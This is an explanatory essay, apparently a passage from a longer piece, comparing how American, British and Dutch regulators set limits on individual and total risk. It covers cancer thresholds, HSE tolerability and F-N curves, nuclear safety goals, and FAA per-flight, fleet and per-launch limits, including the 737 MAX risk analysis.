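They found that the agencies' behaviour depended on both individual risk and the expected number of deaths. Some risks were so high that agencies always acted, and some so low that they never did:

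| Expected deaths in the exposed population | Lifetime risk above which agencies always acted | Lifetime risk below which agencies never acted |
|---|---|---|
| Very few | about 4 in 1,000 | about 1 in 10,000 |
| Largest totals, with exposure across the whole country | about 3 in 10,000 | about one in a million |

Between these levels, agencies mostly regulated a substance if doing so cost less than $2 million per life saved, and left it alone if it cost more. Above the upper level, they acted regardless of cost. The cost figure comes from only 23 chemicals, so it is less certain than the rest.

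When agencies declined to act on a fairly high individual risk, they usually explained that few people would die. Plants that extract phosphorus from ore, for example, release natural radioactive material. The EPA acknowledged that it might have regulated these plants if it had considered only the risk to the most exposed people. It decided not to, mainly because it expected few deaths in total.

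The study has some weaknesses as evidence of what regulators in general consider acceptable. Only six of the decisions behind the combined pattern were made before 1980, so the pattern mostly describes the Reagan administration. Travis and colleagues also had no data on small groups of the public at high risk, so they used 19 workplace decisions instead. They noticed, too, that the standard was changing. Before 1980, regulators had generally ignored only risks below one in a million, whatever the size of the population. Every decision to leave a larger risk alone because few people faced it came after 1983.

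A companion chapter, *On Defining a De Minimis Risk Level for Carcinogens* (Travis and Richter, 1987), mistakenly states that the lower level falls to one in a million as the toll approaches 250 deaths a year. A lifetime risk of one in a million across the entire country would cause about three deaths a year, and 250 deaths a year would require an average lifetime risk of at least 1 in 13,000. The one-in-a-million figure makes sense for a risk that everyone in the country shares, which is how the original article describes it.

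### A formula for population size

Paul Milvy, an analyst at the EPA, proposed a formula for the same relationship in *A General Guideline for Management of Risk from Carcinogens* (Milvy, 1986). The formula made the acceptable lifetime risk depend on the number of people exposed. Milvy explained the reasoning in a chapter of *De Minimis Risk* (Whipple, 1987), a collection of papers from a workshop on small risks.

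Milvy began with two simple rules and rejected both. One gives everyone the same risk limit of one in a million, however many people are exposed. The other permits a total of 236 deaths over a lifetime, whatever the population's size, so the limit for each person is 236 divided by the population *P*. The two rules agree when *P* is 236 million, roughly the population of the United States at the time. For smaller groups, the second rule permits much higher individual risks, such as about 1 in 42 in a town of 10,000 people.

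As a compromise, Milvy took the geometric mean of the two limits, which means multiplying them together and taking the square root:

acceptable lifetime risk = √(10^-6 × 236/P), or about 0.015/√P

| People exposed | Acceptable lifetime risk for each | Expected deaths over 70 years |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 650 | 0.15 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 6,500 | 1.5 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 65,000 | 15 |
| 230,000,000 | about 1 in 1,000,000 | 233 |

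If the population grows a hundredfold, the formula makes the limit for each person ten times stricter, so the permitted number of deaths grows tenfold instead of a hundredfold.

Milvy meant the formula to fit both the data and people's sense of what was reasonable, and did not derive the square root from any principle. For 100 people, the smallest group Milvy applied it to, the formula gives nearly the same risk as 70 years at the fatal accident rate in finance, insurance and real estate, the safest category of work. Milvy doubted that anyone would turn down an office job because of that risk.

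Milvy then compared the formula with 91 estimates of risk from carcinogens, most of them the EPA's. The agency was not considering regulation for ten of the 15 estimates below the formula's line and nine of the 76 above it. A line drawn through the hazards that the EPA had regulated or was considering regulating had almost the same slope, though it lay at risks more than ten times higher. Milvy concluded that EPA officials took population size into account, perhaps without realising it.

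The similar slopes are weaker evidence than they appear, because any collection of hazards will tend to show risk falling as population grows, regardless of what regulators think. Workplaces tend to expose small groups to high risks, while food and air tend to expose large groups to low ones.

Travis and colleagues disagreed with Milvy. In the 58 decisions for which they knew both the individual risk and the number of people exposed, they found no strong correlation between the size of the population and the likelihood of regulation. According to them, regulation depended instead on the expected number of deaths. Whipple, however, wrote that the two analyses had found much the same pattern.

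The two theories are hard to tell apart when everyone exposed runs a similar risk, because the number of people and the individual risk then determine the number of deaths. They differ when a few people bear most of the risk. If all 400,000 people near the ethylbenzene and styrene plants had run the maximum individual risk, there would have been about one cancer every nine years. Because nearly all of them ran a much smaller risk, the EPA expected one in about 300 years. A rule that used only the maximum risk and the size of the population would have overestimated the number of cancers almost 40-fold compared with the EPA's estimate.

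The data can't fully settle the matter. For almost a third of their estimates of total deaths, Travis and colleagues had to rely on figures that agencies had calculated by multiplying the maximum individual risk by the population, so those estimates partly reflect population size.

### Should regulators limit individual risk or total harm?

The legal scholar Matthew Adler criticised limits on individual risk in *Against "Individual Risk"* (2005), partly because they ignore the total number of deaths. Suppose a regulator can afford only one of two projects. The first would eliminate a risk of 1 in 10,000 for 10,000 people, preventing one cancer over 70 years. The second would halve a risk of one in a million for 230 million people, preventing 115 cancers. A regulator who looked only at individual risk would choose the first project and might dismiss the second as not worth discussing.

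The main argument for individual limits is that a limit on total harm can leave a few highly exposed people at serious risk. Approach B's limit of one cancer case a year would have allowed an industry to impose a lifetime cancer risk of 1 in 100 on 7,000 neighbours. Those neighbours may also gain little from the industry, while its customers elsewhere benefit without bearing the risk.

This is a good argument for an individual limit, but not for leaving the total unlimited. A regulator can impose both, as EPA's own graph had shown. EPA's objection that a preferred number of cases would not protect individuals was a response to a proposal to replace the individual benchmark, and it does not apply to adding a second one. EPA's practical objections to a cap were more serious, because the total depends on how officials define a category of sources, and much of it comes from adding up very small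 risks far from the plant, where the estimates are least reliable.

Regulators could also count total harm but give extra weight to people who are worse off, an approach Adler has defended in later work. This would protect highly exposed people without a fixed ceiling. But someone would have to choose the weights, and a company would find it harder to tell in advance whether its plant was acceptable.

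### Can a risk be too small to count?

Even a regulator who cares about total harm has to decide whether to count very small risks. Cyril Comar, a scientist at the Electric Power Research Institute, argued for ignoring most of them in a 1979 editorial that Whipple reprinted. He compared each new risk with the risks that people already face. A young American child in 1975 had a 1 in 1,425 chance of dying that year, and an additional risk of 1 in 100,000 would raise this to 1.014 in 1,425. To let regulators concentrate on larger risks, he suggested ignoring risks of that size for the time being, unless they brought no benefit or were easy to avoid.

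The comparison is reasonable for one child, but if all 213 million Americans in 1975 had faced an extra risk of 1 in 100,000, about 2,100 would have died of it every year. A stricter cutoff only reduces this problem. In the same book, Charles Meinhold describes a proposal by the National Council on Radiation Protection and Measurements to treat a yearly risk of one in ten million as negligible and to leave smaller risks out of estimates of collective harm. If a source of radiation exposed 230 million people to a risk just under that level, it could cause almost 23 deaths a year, and the estimate would include none of them.

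The philosopher Derek Parfit discussed this kind of error in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), arguing that people should not ignore a tiny chance if it affects a great many people or if they take it a great many times. One of his examples is a nuclear reactor with a thousand components, each with a one-in-a-million chance per day of failing and causing a catastrophe. An engineer who ignored one-in-a-million chances would ignore every component, even though the whole reactor would have about a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe each day. A country with 100 such reactors could expect a catastrophe every ten days.

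Björn Lundgren and H. Orri Stefánsson argued in *Against the De Minimis Principle* (2020) that no threshold for ignoring risks can be justified in a theory of how people ought to decide. Their example is a product that is certain to kill one of its 230 million users, though nobody knows which one. If the threshold applies to each user's risk of 1 in 230 million, the manufacturer may ignore a certain death. If it applies to the chance that anybody dies, the manufacturer has to identify and add up all the small risks that the product creates before it can ignore any of them. Ordinary decision makers rarely have the information to do this, and avoiding such work was the main attraction of a threshold.

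One reply is that regulators don't need a universal threshold. They can choose one for a particular activity and include everyone it affects. This was close to the consensus at the workshop, where participants agreed that a single de minimis number for all purposes was impractical. Setting a threshold for each activity makes the calculation manageable, but it doesn't address the combined risk from many activities that each fall just below their own threshold. Joshua Menkes and R. Scott Frey raised that concern in their contribution to Whipple's book, and also asked who had the authority to set the threshold.

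A second reply is that regulators may ignore a risk because their staff is limited, without implying that the harm is unimportant. Sheldon Meyers, who worked in the EPA's radiation office, preferred the phrase "below regulatory concern" to "de minimis". Tracking the radioactive material in every household smoke detector, for instance, is impractical. This reply seems right, but it justifies a threshold only where checking or reducing the risk is expensive. If a company could remove a tiny risk from millions of people at almost no cost, inspectors' limited time would be a poor reason to leave it in place. Comar's exception for risks that are easy to avoid covers such cases.

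Raymond Donnelly, an official at OSHA, the workplace regulator, explained that the agency could not inspect all of the country's five million workplaces, so it exempted many with good safety records from regular inspections. Workers at an exempt site could still file a complaint and obtain an inspection, which gave OSHA a way to correct a mistaken exemption. Donnelly pointed out that workers had no similar way to override a decision that a chemical posed too little risk to need a standard, although employers still had a general duty to keep workplaces free of recognised hazards.

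## How did regulators limit accidents that kill many people at once?

An explosion at a chemical works can kill hundreds of people in an afternoon, unlike the cancers that the EPA counted, which would have occurred one at a time, years apart, and mostly without anyone knowing the cause. British and Dutch regulators limited the risk to each person near such a site, then set a separate limit on how often one accident could kill a given number of people. American nuclear regulators instead set targets for each reactor, so the total risk depended on the number of reactors.

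### The British tolerability framework

In 1986 Sir Frank Layfield reported on a public inquiry into Sizewell B, a proposed nuclear power station. He recommended that the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's regulator of workplaces and nuclear sites, publish the levels of risk it considered tolerable. HSE published them in 1988, although many experts thought the public could not grasp such figures, and revised them in *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1992).

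The framework sets an upper and a lower limit on risk. HSE regards a risk above the upper limit as intolerable whatever the benefits, except in extraordinary circumstances. It regards a risk below the lower limit as "broadly acceptable" and does not usually ask for more precautions. If a risk falls between the limits, the operator must make it *as low as reasonably practicable* (ALARP), which means paying for any further safety measure unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes.

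| Risk of death per year | What it limits | HSE's justification |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | The most that workers should face for much of their careers | About the most that any large group of British workers ordinarily accepted. Only fishermen and small groups such as divers and helicopter pilots faced more |
| 1 in 10,000 | The most that a large industrial plant should impose on any member of the public | A tenth of the workers' limit, and about the average risk of dying in a traffic accident |
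| 1 in a million | The level below which a risk is broadly acceptable | About the risk of being electrocuted at home, which does not change how people behave |

All three numbers come from comparisons with risks that people already faced. This is a weak basis for the workers' limit, because a miner may accept a dangerous job when no better one is available. For the public, HSE argued that people demand much lower risks when somebody else imposes them. That argument supports a stricter limit for the public, but it does not justify making the limit exactly ten times stricter.

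Michael Barnes, who led a later inquiry into a reactor at Hinkley Point, wanted to limit the risk to the public to 1 in 100,000. HSE adopted that figure as a benchmark for new nuclear stations, which could meet it, and kept 1 in 10,000 as the maximum for industry in general. Barnes also proposed that the average risk to a plant's workers should not exceed 1 in 5,000. HSE declined to make this a standard because an operator could lower the average without making anyone safer, by counting office staff who never go near the reactor.

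Suppose a safety measure would prevent 0.01 deaths a year for 20 years, or 0.2 deaths in all. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, a since-withdrawn manual for inspectors of major chemical sites, put the value of preventing one death at about £1.65 million in 2008, which makes the measure's benefit worth £330,000. Under ALARP, an operator whose existing risk is near the bottom of the tolerable range has to spend up to roughly that amount on the measure. An operator near the top might have to spend ten times as much, or £3.3 million, though the manual gives ten only as a suggested maximum. When the manual was written, HSE had not settled how the multiple should rise between the bottom and top of the range.

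This duty affects far more workplaces than the upper limits do. HSE's *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001) extended the framework to all the risks HSE regulates and acknowledged that the limits "rarely bite". In 1999–2000 the risk of death was about 1 in 21,000 a year for construction workers and 1 in 389,000 for service workers. HSE also expects operators to follow established good practice whatever the estimated risk. A factory must keep the guard on a dangerous machine even if the machine runs for only a few minutes.

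The British limits are risks per year, whereas the American cancer limits are risks over a lifetime. Over 70 years, the risk level at which HSE usually stops asking for improvements adds up to about 1 in 14,000, close to the EPA's flexible ceiling of 1 in 10,000. Someone exposed at the limit for the public for 70 years would have about a 1 in 143 chance of dying from the hazard, and a worker exposed at the upper limit for 40 years would have about a 1 in 25 chance.

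HSE's limits also cover all deaths from a hazard, sudden deaths as well as cancers. HSE estimated that a fatal accident typically shortens the victim's life by 35 years, and a cancer caused by radiation by about 15.

### Why a limit on individual risk misses disasters

HSE gives the example of a supermarket near a chemical plant, at a spot where a resident would have a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of receiving a dangerous dose of gas, heat or blast. A customer who shops there for two hours a week is present for one hour in 84, so their risk is only about 1 in 8 million a year. Every shopper could be well within any limit on individual risk, yet a release when the shop is busy could still kill many people at once. When advising on planning applications, HSE therefore treated a shop that held 100 people at its busiest as equivalent to ten houses, and one that held 300 as equivalent to 30.

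A large accident also does harm that a death count leaves out. It can force an evacuation, make land unusable and destroy confidence in whoever was supposed to prevent it. HSE would have liked to multiply each of these harms by its probability, add them up and compare the total with the benefits of the activity. It had no agreed way to value them, so it instead estimated how often an accident would kill a given number of people.

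HSE used Canvey Island, a cluster of oil, gas and chemical installations on the Thames, as its reference point. It calculated that, after safety improvements, the chance of an accident there with more than 1,500 casualties was about 1 in 5,000 a year. Parliament discussed the findings, and ministers judged the remaining risk just tolerable. HSE also considered the Thames Barrier, which engineers had to design so that a freak tide would overtop it less than once in 1,000 years.

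HSE turned the Canvey judgement, a political decision about one island, into a general criterion for major industrial sites. Under this criterion, an accident that kills 50 or more people is intolerable if its estimated frequency is more than 1 in 5,000 a year. A government advisory committee had previously used the same decision to set the same frequency limit for an accident killing 500, ten times as many people.

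### The F-N curve

Regulators use an *F-N curve* to assess accidents that a limit for 50 deaths does not cover, such as those that kill 10 or 1,000 people. The curve is a graph of the frequency *F* of accidents that kill *N* or more people. To draw it, an analyst lists the possible accidents at a site and estimates how often each would happen and how many people it would kill. For each value of *N*, the analyst adds the frequencies of all accidents that would kill at least that many people.

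The regulator draws a limit on the same graph, usually of the form

F(N) ≤ C / N^a

The constant *C* sets the height of the line, and *a* sets how steeply it falls. If *a* is 1, an accident that kills ten times as many people must be ten times rarer. If *a* is 2, it must be 100 times rarer.

HSE's withdrawn manual assumes that *a* is 1. A line through 50 deaths at 1 in 5,000 a year then has a *C* of 0.01. The Dutch limit for industrial sites, according to TU Delft's *Safety Standards*, a university textbook, has a *C* of 0.001 and an *a* of 2:

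- British line: F(N) ≤ 0.01 / N
- Dutch line: F(N) ≤ 0.001 / N²

Consider an imaginary chemical plant with two possible accidents. A small leak would kill 10 people and happens once in 10,000 years. A large one would kill 100 and happens once in 100,000 years. Both count towards the frequency of accidents that kill 10 or more:

| Deaths | Plant's frequency per year | British limit | Dutch limit |
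|---|---|---|---|
| 10 or more | about 1 in 9,100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 100 or more | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 million |

The plant easily passes the British test but fails the Dutch one at both points. To meet the Dutch limit, its owner would have to make the large leak 100 times rarer. The Dutch limit is 100 times stricter than the British one at 10 deaths and 10,000 times stricter at 1,000 deaths. In *Risk Criteria*, Lewis (2007), a safety consultant, found that national limits differed by a factor of more than 100 and questioned the merits of the Dutch limit because it was so restrictive.

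The difference mattered less in practice, because neither country applied its line as a strict legal limit. Dutch municipalities treated theirs as a reference value and had some freedom to depart from it, according to *Veranderingen externe veiligheidsbeleid* (LPVL, 2020), a guide by a national network of safety specialists. In Britain, HSE told its inspectors not to force a site to reduce risks that were purely societal. *Tolerable or Acceptable* (Ale, 2005) found that the two systems produced surprisingly similar levels of risk and land use.

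The Netherlands has since moved away from the curve. A government evaluation concluded that the curve did not match how officials and residents thought about danger, and that planners discussed safety too late. Under a law in force since January 2024, authorities instead map the areas where a fire, explosion or toxic cloud could kill people indoors. LPVL describes extra standards that can apply to new buildings there. A map is easier to use for deciding where to put a school, but it doesn't show how likely a disaster is or how many people it would kill.

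### Dividing a national limit among many sites

An F-N limit for one site does not cap the number of sites. If 1,000 plants each had a 1 in 10 million chance per year of an accident killing 100 people, all of them would meet the Dutch limit, and the country would average one such accident every 10,000 years. With 10,000 plants, it would average one every 1,000 years.

TU Delft explains how to start from a national limit instead. A Dutch advisory committee on flood defences proposed this rule for the yearly deaths from an activity:

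expected deaths + 3 × standard deviation ≤ 100β

The standard deviation measures how much the number of deaths varies from year to year. The factor β is larger for risks that people choose and smaller for those that others impose on them. For rare disasters the standard deviation is much larger than the expected number, so the expected number can be ignored. If there are *M* independent sites, each with a probability *p* per year of an accident that kills *N* people, the standard deviation is about N√(Mp). The limit for each site is then

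p ≤ (100β / 3)² / (M × N²)

With β at 0.03 and 1,000 sites, this becomes 0.001 / N², which is the Dutch line. The N² appears because the rule limits the variation in deaths as well as the average. Because the formula also includes the number of sites, *M*, each site must become twice as safe if the number of sites doubles. The official Dutch line had no such term, so it stayed the same however many plants the country built. The match does not prove that the line came from this formula, since the textbook's table suggests a β of 0.01 for factories.

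A company can divide a limit in the same way. Lewis imagines a company that could survive an accident killing 10 or more people once every 10 years, and an accident killing 100 or more once every 300 years. If the company has 30 facilities and shares the risk equally, the limit for each facility is one of the smaller accidents every 300 years and one of the larger every 9,000. Lewis warns against giving bigger facilities a bigger share, because managers could misuse this to keep a dangerous site within its limit.

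HSE tried limiting the total risk from a programme of reactors, but later abandoned that approach. In a 1988 document, it judged that one major accident in 10,000 years across the whole programme was just tolerable. This allowed each reactor a risk of at most 1 in 200,000 a year if there were 20 reactors, or 1 in 500,000 if there were 50. In 1992 HSE still believed there was a maximum number of reactors the country could tolerate, but it could not say what that number was. The risks of future designs were unknown, and competing companies would propose stations one at a time. HSE decided to limit the risk of a major accident at each plant instead.

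A limit on each site depends on how a site is defined, just as the EPA's proposed cap on cases depended on how officials defined a category. Suppose two neighbouring plants each have a 1 in 12,500 chance per year of an accident that kills 100 people. Both meet the British limit of 1 in 10,000. If one company buys both and runs them as a single site, their combined risk is 1 in 6,250, which exceeds the limit even though the plants are no more dangerous than before. A regulator who applied an F-N limit to AI agents would also have to decide whether it covered a single deployment or a whole fleet.

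### Is one accident that kills 100 worse than 100 that kill one?

A limit with an *a* of 2 treats one large accident as worse than many small ones with the same total number of deaths. Safety specialists call this *scale aversion* and disagree about whether regulators should adopt it.

Supporters of giving disasters extra weight point out that the public reacts much more strongly to a disaster than to the same number of scattered deaths. HSE's *COMAH Safety Reports* quotes HSE's solicitors, who took this view and advised that decisions about which safety costs are disproportionate should reflect "large numbers of people being killed in one go". The disruption that follows a disaster is another reason for the extra weight.

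The objection is that scale aversion can lead to more deaths. Suppose a town must choose between two plants. Plant A would kill 10 people once in 100,000 years, and Plant B would kill 100 people once in 5 million years. Plant B would cause a fifth as many deaths on average. Under the Dutch line, Plant A is acceptable but Plant B is not, because the limit for an accident that kills 100 people is once in 10 million years.

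Evans and Verlander (1997), in *What Is Wrong with Criterion FN-Lines for Judging the Tolerability of Risk?*, went further and argued that F-N limits of any kind are inconsistent and can lead to unreasonable conclusions. The British line, which has no scale aversion, can also produce odd results. A site that lay exactly on the line for every number of deaths up to 1,000 would pass, although it would kill about 0.075 people a year on average. A site whose only possible accident killed 100 people once in 9,000 years would fail, although it would kill only about 0.011 people a year. It would fail because a site's curve may not cross the line at any point, however far below the line the rest of the curve lies.

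Evans and Verlander preferred to minimise the average harm from accidents. Analysts would score each accident's severity, multiply the score by the accident's frequency and add up the results. They could still give large accidents extra weight by making the score rise faster than the number of deaths. HSE moved partway towards this approach. In a manual that has since been withdrawn, it reported that research had questioned explicit scale aversion and told inspectors to rely on the expected number of deaths. It still used the F-N criterion to work out where the intolerable region began.

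An average hides the difference between frequent small accidents and a rare catastrophe. Lewis knew of no organisation that set a limit on expected deaths alone. Much of the case for scale aversion, though, concerns evacuations, lost land and lost trust. It would be better to count those harms directly where analysts can estimate them, because the number of deaths is a poor guide to them. For example, a reactor accident that kills few people can force a city to evacuate, while a ferry disaster can kill hundreds without making any land uninhabitable.

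### The American nuclear safety goals

In 1986 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses the country's reactors, adopted safety goals that compared the risk from a nuclear plant with the other risks people face. For an average person living within a mile of a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1% of the risk of death from all other accidents. For people within ten miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should not exceed 0.1% of the risk of fatal cancer from all other causes.

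At the time, an American's yearly chance of dying was about 1 in 2,000 from an accident and 1 in 500 from cancer. The goals therefore came to about 1 in 2 million and 1 in 500,000 a year. The NRC meant the cancer goal to address the risk to society, but it is an average risk per person. A plant with a million people living within ten miles could meet the goal while causing two cancer deaths a year, whereas a plant with 10,000 people living that close could cause only one every 50 years.

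These goals are hard to check, because analysts have to predict how radiation would spread and whom it would reach. In 1990 the NRC endorsed a simpler subsidiary target, that the chance of severe damage to a reactor's core should be less than 1 in 10,000 per *reactor-year*, meaning one reactor running for one year. The number of accidents this permits grows with the number of reactors. The United States has roughly 100 and the world has somewhat more than 400:

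| Reactors, each exactly at the target | Average time between core-damage accidents | Chance of at least one in 40 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 years | 0.4% |
| 100 | 100 years | 33% |
| 400 | 25 years | 80% |

For 400 reactors to average no more than one such accident per century, each reactor's risk must be at most 1 in 40,000 a year. Similarly, a fixed limit per flight or per rocket launch allows more accidents in total as the number of flights or launches grows.

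Core damage does not always harm the public. At Three Mile Island in 1979, about half of a reactor's core melted, but the containment building held in most of the radioactive material. The 1986 policy therefore also proposed a guideline of less than one large release of radioactivity per million reactor-years. For 400 reactors, that would mean less than one every 2,500 years.

The last column of the table assumes that reactors fail independently. At Fukushima in 2011, a single earthquake and tsunami led to meltdowns in three reactors at the same plant.

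## What happened to per-flight and per-launch limits as traffic grew?

Aviation regulators limit the probability of a dangerous failure per flight hour, and space regulators limit casualties per launch. As with nuclear reactors, the total harm these limits permit grows with the number of flight hours or launches. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates both activities in the United States. When it finds a fault in aircraft already in service, it estimates the risk to the whole fleet over its remaining years, but its launch limits include no such total across launches. The lack of a total has mattered more since companies began planning to launch tens of thousands of satellites and later let them fall back to Earth.

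### One in a billion per flight hour

Makers of large aircraft have to consider every *failure condition*, a dangerous state that one or more failures could cause. A condition is catastrophic if it would kill several people and normally destroy the aircraft. Under the FAA's guidance for manufacturers, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), each catastrophic condition should have an average probability of about one in a billion (10^-9) or less per flight hour.

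The number comes from British regulators' work on Concorde, the supersonic airliner, which began in the 1960s. They reached it in three steps:

1. They estimated that severe accidents of all kinds happened about once in a million flight hours.
2. They attributed roughly 10% of those accidents to the aircraft's systems. All catastrophic system failures together should therefore happen no more than once in 10 million hours.
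3. Adding up every possible system failure proved impractical. They assumed instead that an aircraft had no more than 100 catastrophic failure conditions, and gave each an equal share of the total.

10^-6 × 0.1 / 100 = 10^-9 per flight hour

The first two figures were rough estimates of how safe flying already was. The third, the assumption of 100 conditions, was chosen for convenience, and *AMJ 25.1309*, a European version of the guidance, describes it as arbitrary. An aircraft with 300 such conditions, each exactly at the limit, would have three times the total risk the British regulators intended.

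The FAA adopted the approach in 1982. Its current guidance makes the permitted probability 100 times smaller at each step up in severity:

| Severity | Typical effect | Highest probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Passengers are uncomfortable, or the crew has slightly more work | about 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Safety margins shrink significantly, and some people may be injured | about 1 in 100,000 |
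| Hazardous | A small number of people suffer serious or fatal injuries | about 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Several people die, normally with the loss of the aircraft | about 1 in a billion |

A manufacturer must also show that no single failure can cause a catastrophe. A catastrophe usually takes several failures at once, so engineers multiply the probabilities of those failures to get the chance that they all happen. If two independent systems each have a 1 in 32,000 chance of failing in a given hour, the chance that both fail in that hour is about one in a billion. This calculation is valid only if the failures are independent, so the FAA expects engineers to look for anything that could disable both systems, such as a fire, a bird strike or a maintenance error repeated on both.

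The British calculation does not depend on how much people fly. If every aircraft had 100 catastrophic conditions exactly at the limit, an industry that flew a million hours a year would have one catastrophic system failure every ten years, while one that flew 100 million hours would have ten every year. The regulators had aimed to make new designs at least as safe as existing ones.

In practice, the total can be much lower, because many conditions are far less likely than the limit allows. The FAA warns that the figures are not its goals for the accident rate. It has kept them because it considers the safety of aircraft in service acceptable, and it credits the design rules as well as the figures for that safety.

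### A separate limit for the whole fleet

Once an aircraft is in service, the FAA may discover a fault that nobody had considered, or one that is more common than the manufacturer predicted. According to the FAA's draft policy, *Risk Assessment Methodology for Transport Category Airplanes*, engineers once decided what to do about most such faults by judgement, guided loosely by the certification figures. In 2011 the agency introduced a formal method, the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology (TARAM). It released a revised version for comment in March 2025, according to *FAA Publishes Risk Assessment Guidance for Public Comment* (2025), an article by MARPA, a trade association for makers of aircraft parts.

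The revised draft, FAA's *Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology (TARAM) Handbook*, has engineers calculate two figures for each fault. For a fault that is equally likely in every flight hour, they are:

fleet risk = hours the fleet has left × faults per hour × chance that a fault causes an accident × deaths per accident

individual risk = faults per hour × chance that a fault causes an accident × share of the people aboard who die

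The guideline for fleet risk is three expected deaths over the remaining life of the affected aircraft, assuming nobody is required to fix the fault. The guideline for individual risk is a 1 in 10 million chance of death per flight hour. Officials consider both when they decide whether a fault is a safety problem.

Take an imaginary faulty valve that fails once in 10 million flight hours. One failure in 100 causes a crash that kills all 150 people aboard, so the individual risk is one in a billion per hour. If each aircraft will fly 3,000 hours a year for another 20 years, the size of the fleet makes a large difference:

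| Aircraft with the valve | Hours left | Expected crashes | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6 million | 0.006 | 0.9 |
| 5,000 | 300 million | 0.3 | 45 |

The larger fleet is 15 times over the fleet guideline, although each passenger's risk is the same in both fleets and 100 times below the individual guideline. A condition that just meets the one-in-a-billion limit when the FAA certifies an aircraft could therefore exceed the fleet guideline if the aircraft sells well. The handbook tells engineers not to use TARAM to reopen earlier certification decisions, so the two standards can give different results for the same condition.

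The individual guideline is stricter only when few flying hours remain, which means fewer than 200,000 if each crash kills 150 people. Ten old aircraft with five years left might have only 150,000 hours between them. A fault that caused a crash once in 8 million hours would put their passengers' risk above the individual guideline, but the expected number of deaths would be only 2.8.

For aircraft that carry fewer than 150 people, the FAA replaces expected deaths with *weighted events*, which weight each accident by the share of people aboard who die. The guideline is 0.02 weighted events, equivalent to a 2% chance of a crash that kills everyone aboard. Without this adjustment, a fleet of 30-seat aircraft could have a 10% chance of such a crash before it reached three expected deaths.

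Other guidelines apply while the manufacturer and airlines correct a fault. Fleet risk during that period should again stay below three deaths, or below one if the aim is to prevent a second catastrophic accident. Officials should consider urgent action if individual risk exceeds 1 in 1,000,000 per flight hour, and aircraft should not carry paying passengers if it exceeds 1 in 100,000.

TARAM has two important gaps as a limit on total harm. It assesses one fault at a time, so a fleet with 50 faults could have almost 150 expected deaths without any fault exceeding the guideline. Its figures are also guidelines, not "risk thresholds that limit or compel safety action".

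The Boeing 737 MAX showed how much this second gap can matter. A Lion Air 737 MAX crashed in October 2018 after a faulty sensor led the aircraft's software to push its nose down. The House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report* describes the TARAM analysis that the FAA prepared that December. The FAA had already reminded pilots how to respond to the problem, and it assumed that 99 in 100 would do so correctly. Even so, it forecast more than 15 further fatal crashes and over 2,900 deaths during the 30-year life of a fleet of 4,800 aircraft, unless Boeing changed the software.

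The FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the change, which the agency expected by July 2019. Boeing delivered nearly 150 more MAXs between the first crash and March 2019, when a second one crashed in Ethiopia and killed everyone aboard. The committee could not establish which senior FAA leaders had known about the forecast.

The FAA did not plan to leave the fault uncorrected for 30 years, so the risk until July is a fairer test of its decision than the 2,900 deaths. Fifteen crashes among 4,800 aircraft over 30 years is about one per 9,600 aircraft-years. At that rate, with about 400 aircraft flying for seven months, the chance of another crash before the fix was about 1 in 40, or nearly five expected deaths. This rough estimate is well above the one death that the 2025 draft gives as a guideline after a first crash.

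The true risk was probably higher. The committee thought it far too optimistic to assume that only one pilot in 100 would fail, because one of Boeing's test pilots had reacted too slowly in a simulator. Assuming that ten in 100 would fail would have made the forecast ten times worse. The National Academies' *Evaluation of the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology* (2022) found that neither the TARAM handbook then in use nor the order behind it explained how officials should account for such uncertainty.

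### Limits for each rocket launch

The FAA limits both the total risk from a launch and the risk to any one person. eCFR's *Safety criteria*, the text of the rules in August 2026, sets these limits for the public:

- The expected number of casualties among the public as a whole must not exceed 1 × 10^-4 per launch, or one casualty in 10,000 launches.
- The probability that any one member of the public becomes a casualty must not exceed 1 × 10^-6, or one in a million, per launch.

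A casualty can be an injury or a death. The first limit excludes people in aircraft, whom the FAA protects with a separate rule, and staff at neighbouring launch facilities, who may face higher risks. The same two limits apply separately to each re-entry of a vehicle designed to return from space.

The first limit does what the EPA declined to do for benzene, in that it caps the expected number of people harmed. But the cap starts afresh with every launch:

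| Launches a year, each at the limits | Expected casualties | Highest yearly risk to one person |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | one every 1,000 years | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1,000 | one every 10 years | about 1 in 1,000 |

The last column describes someone who faces the maximum risk at every launch, which is unlikely if the launches are spread across several sites. At 1,000 launches, that person's risk would be ten times the most that Britain's HSE thinks an industrial plant should impose on a member of the public, although HSE's limit covers only deaths.

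The collective limit was lower until 2016. An operator had to meet a limit of 30 × 10^-6 for each of three hazards (debris, toxic gas and distant blast waves), so a launch could have a combined total of up to 90 × 10^-6. FAA's *Changing the Collective Risk Limits for Launches and Reentries* (2016) replaced the three limits with a single limit of 1 × 10^-4 for all the hazards together. The agency also decided to round estimates to one significant digit, which allowed a launch with an estimate of 149 × 10^-6 to pass. These changes raised the highest permitted total by about two-thirds.

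The FAA had copied its old limit from the US Air Force. After more than 5,000 launches under that limit, the Air Force concluded in 2010 that it could safely move to a combined limit of 100 × 10^-6, and NASA adopted the same figure that year. The FAA argued that it had no grounds to be stricter with private companies, since the law lets it regulate them only as far as safety requires. The old limit also hindered some commercial flights to the International Space Station, and companies had to apply for waivers. The FAA estimated that needing fewer waivers would save $8 million to $17 million.

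Some commenters on the change warned against relying on the clean record of past launches. The FAA replied that it was relying on the judgement of the Air Force and NASA instead. The warning was sound, because 5,000 launches are too few to test limits this low. Even if each had carried a risk of 1 × 10^-4, the expected number of casualties would have been only 0.5, with about a 60% chance of none.

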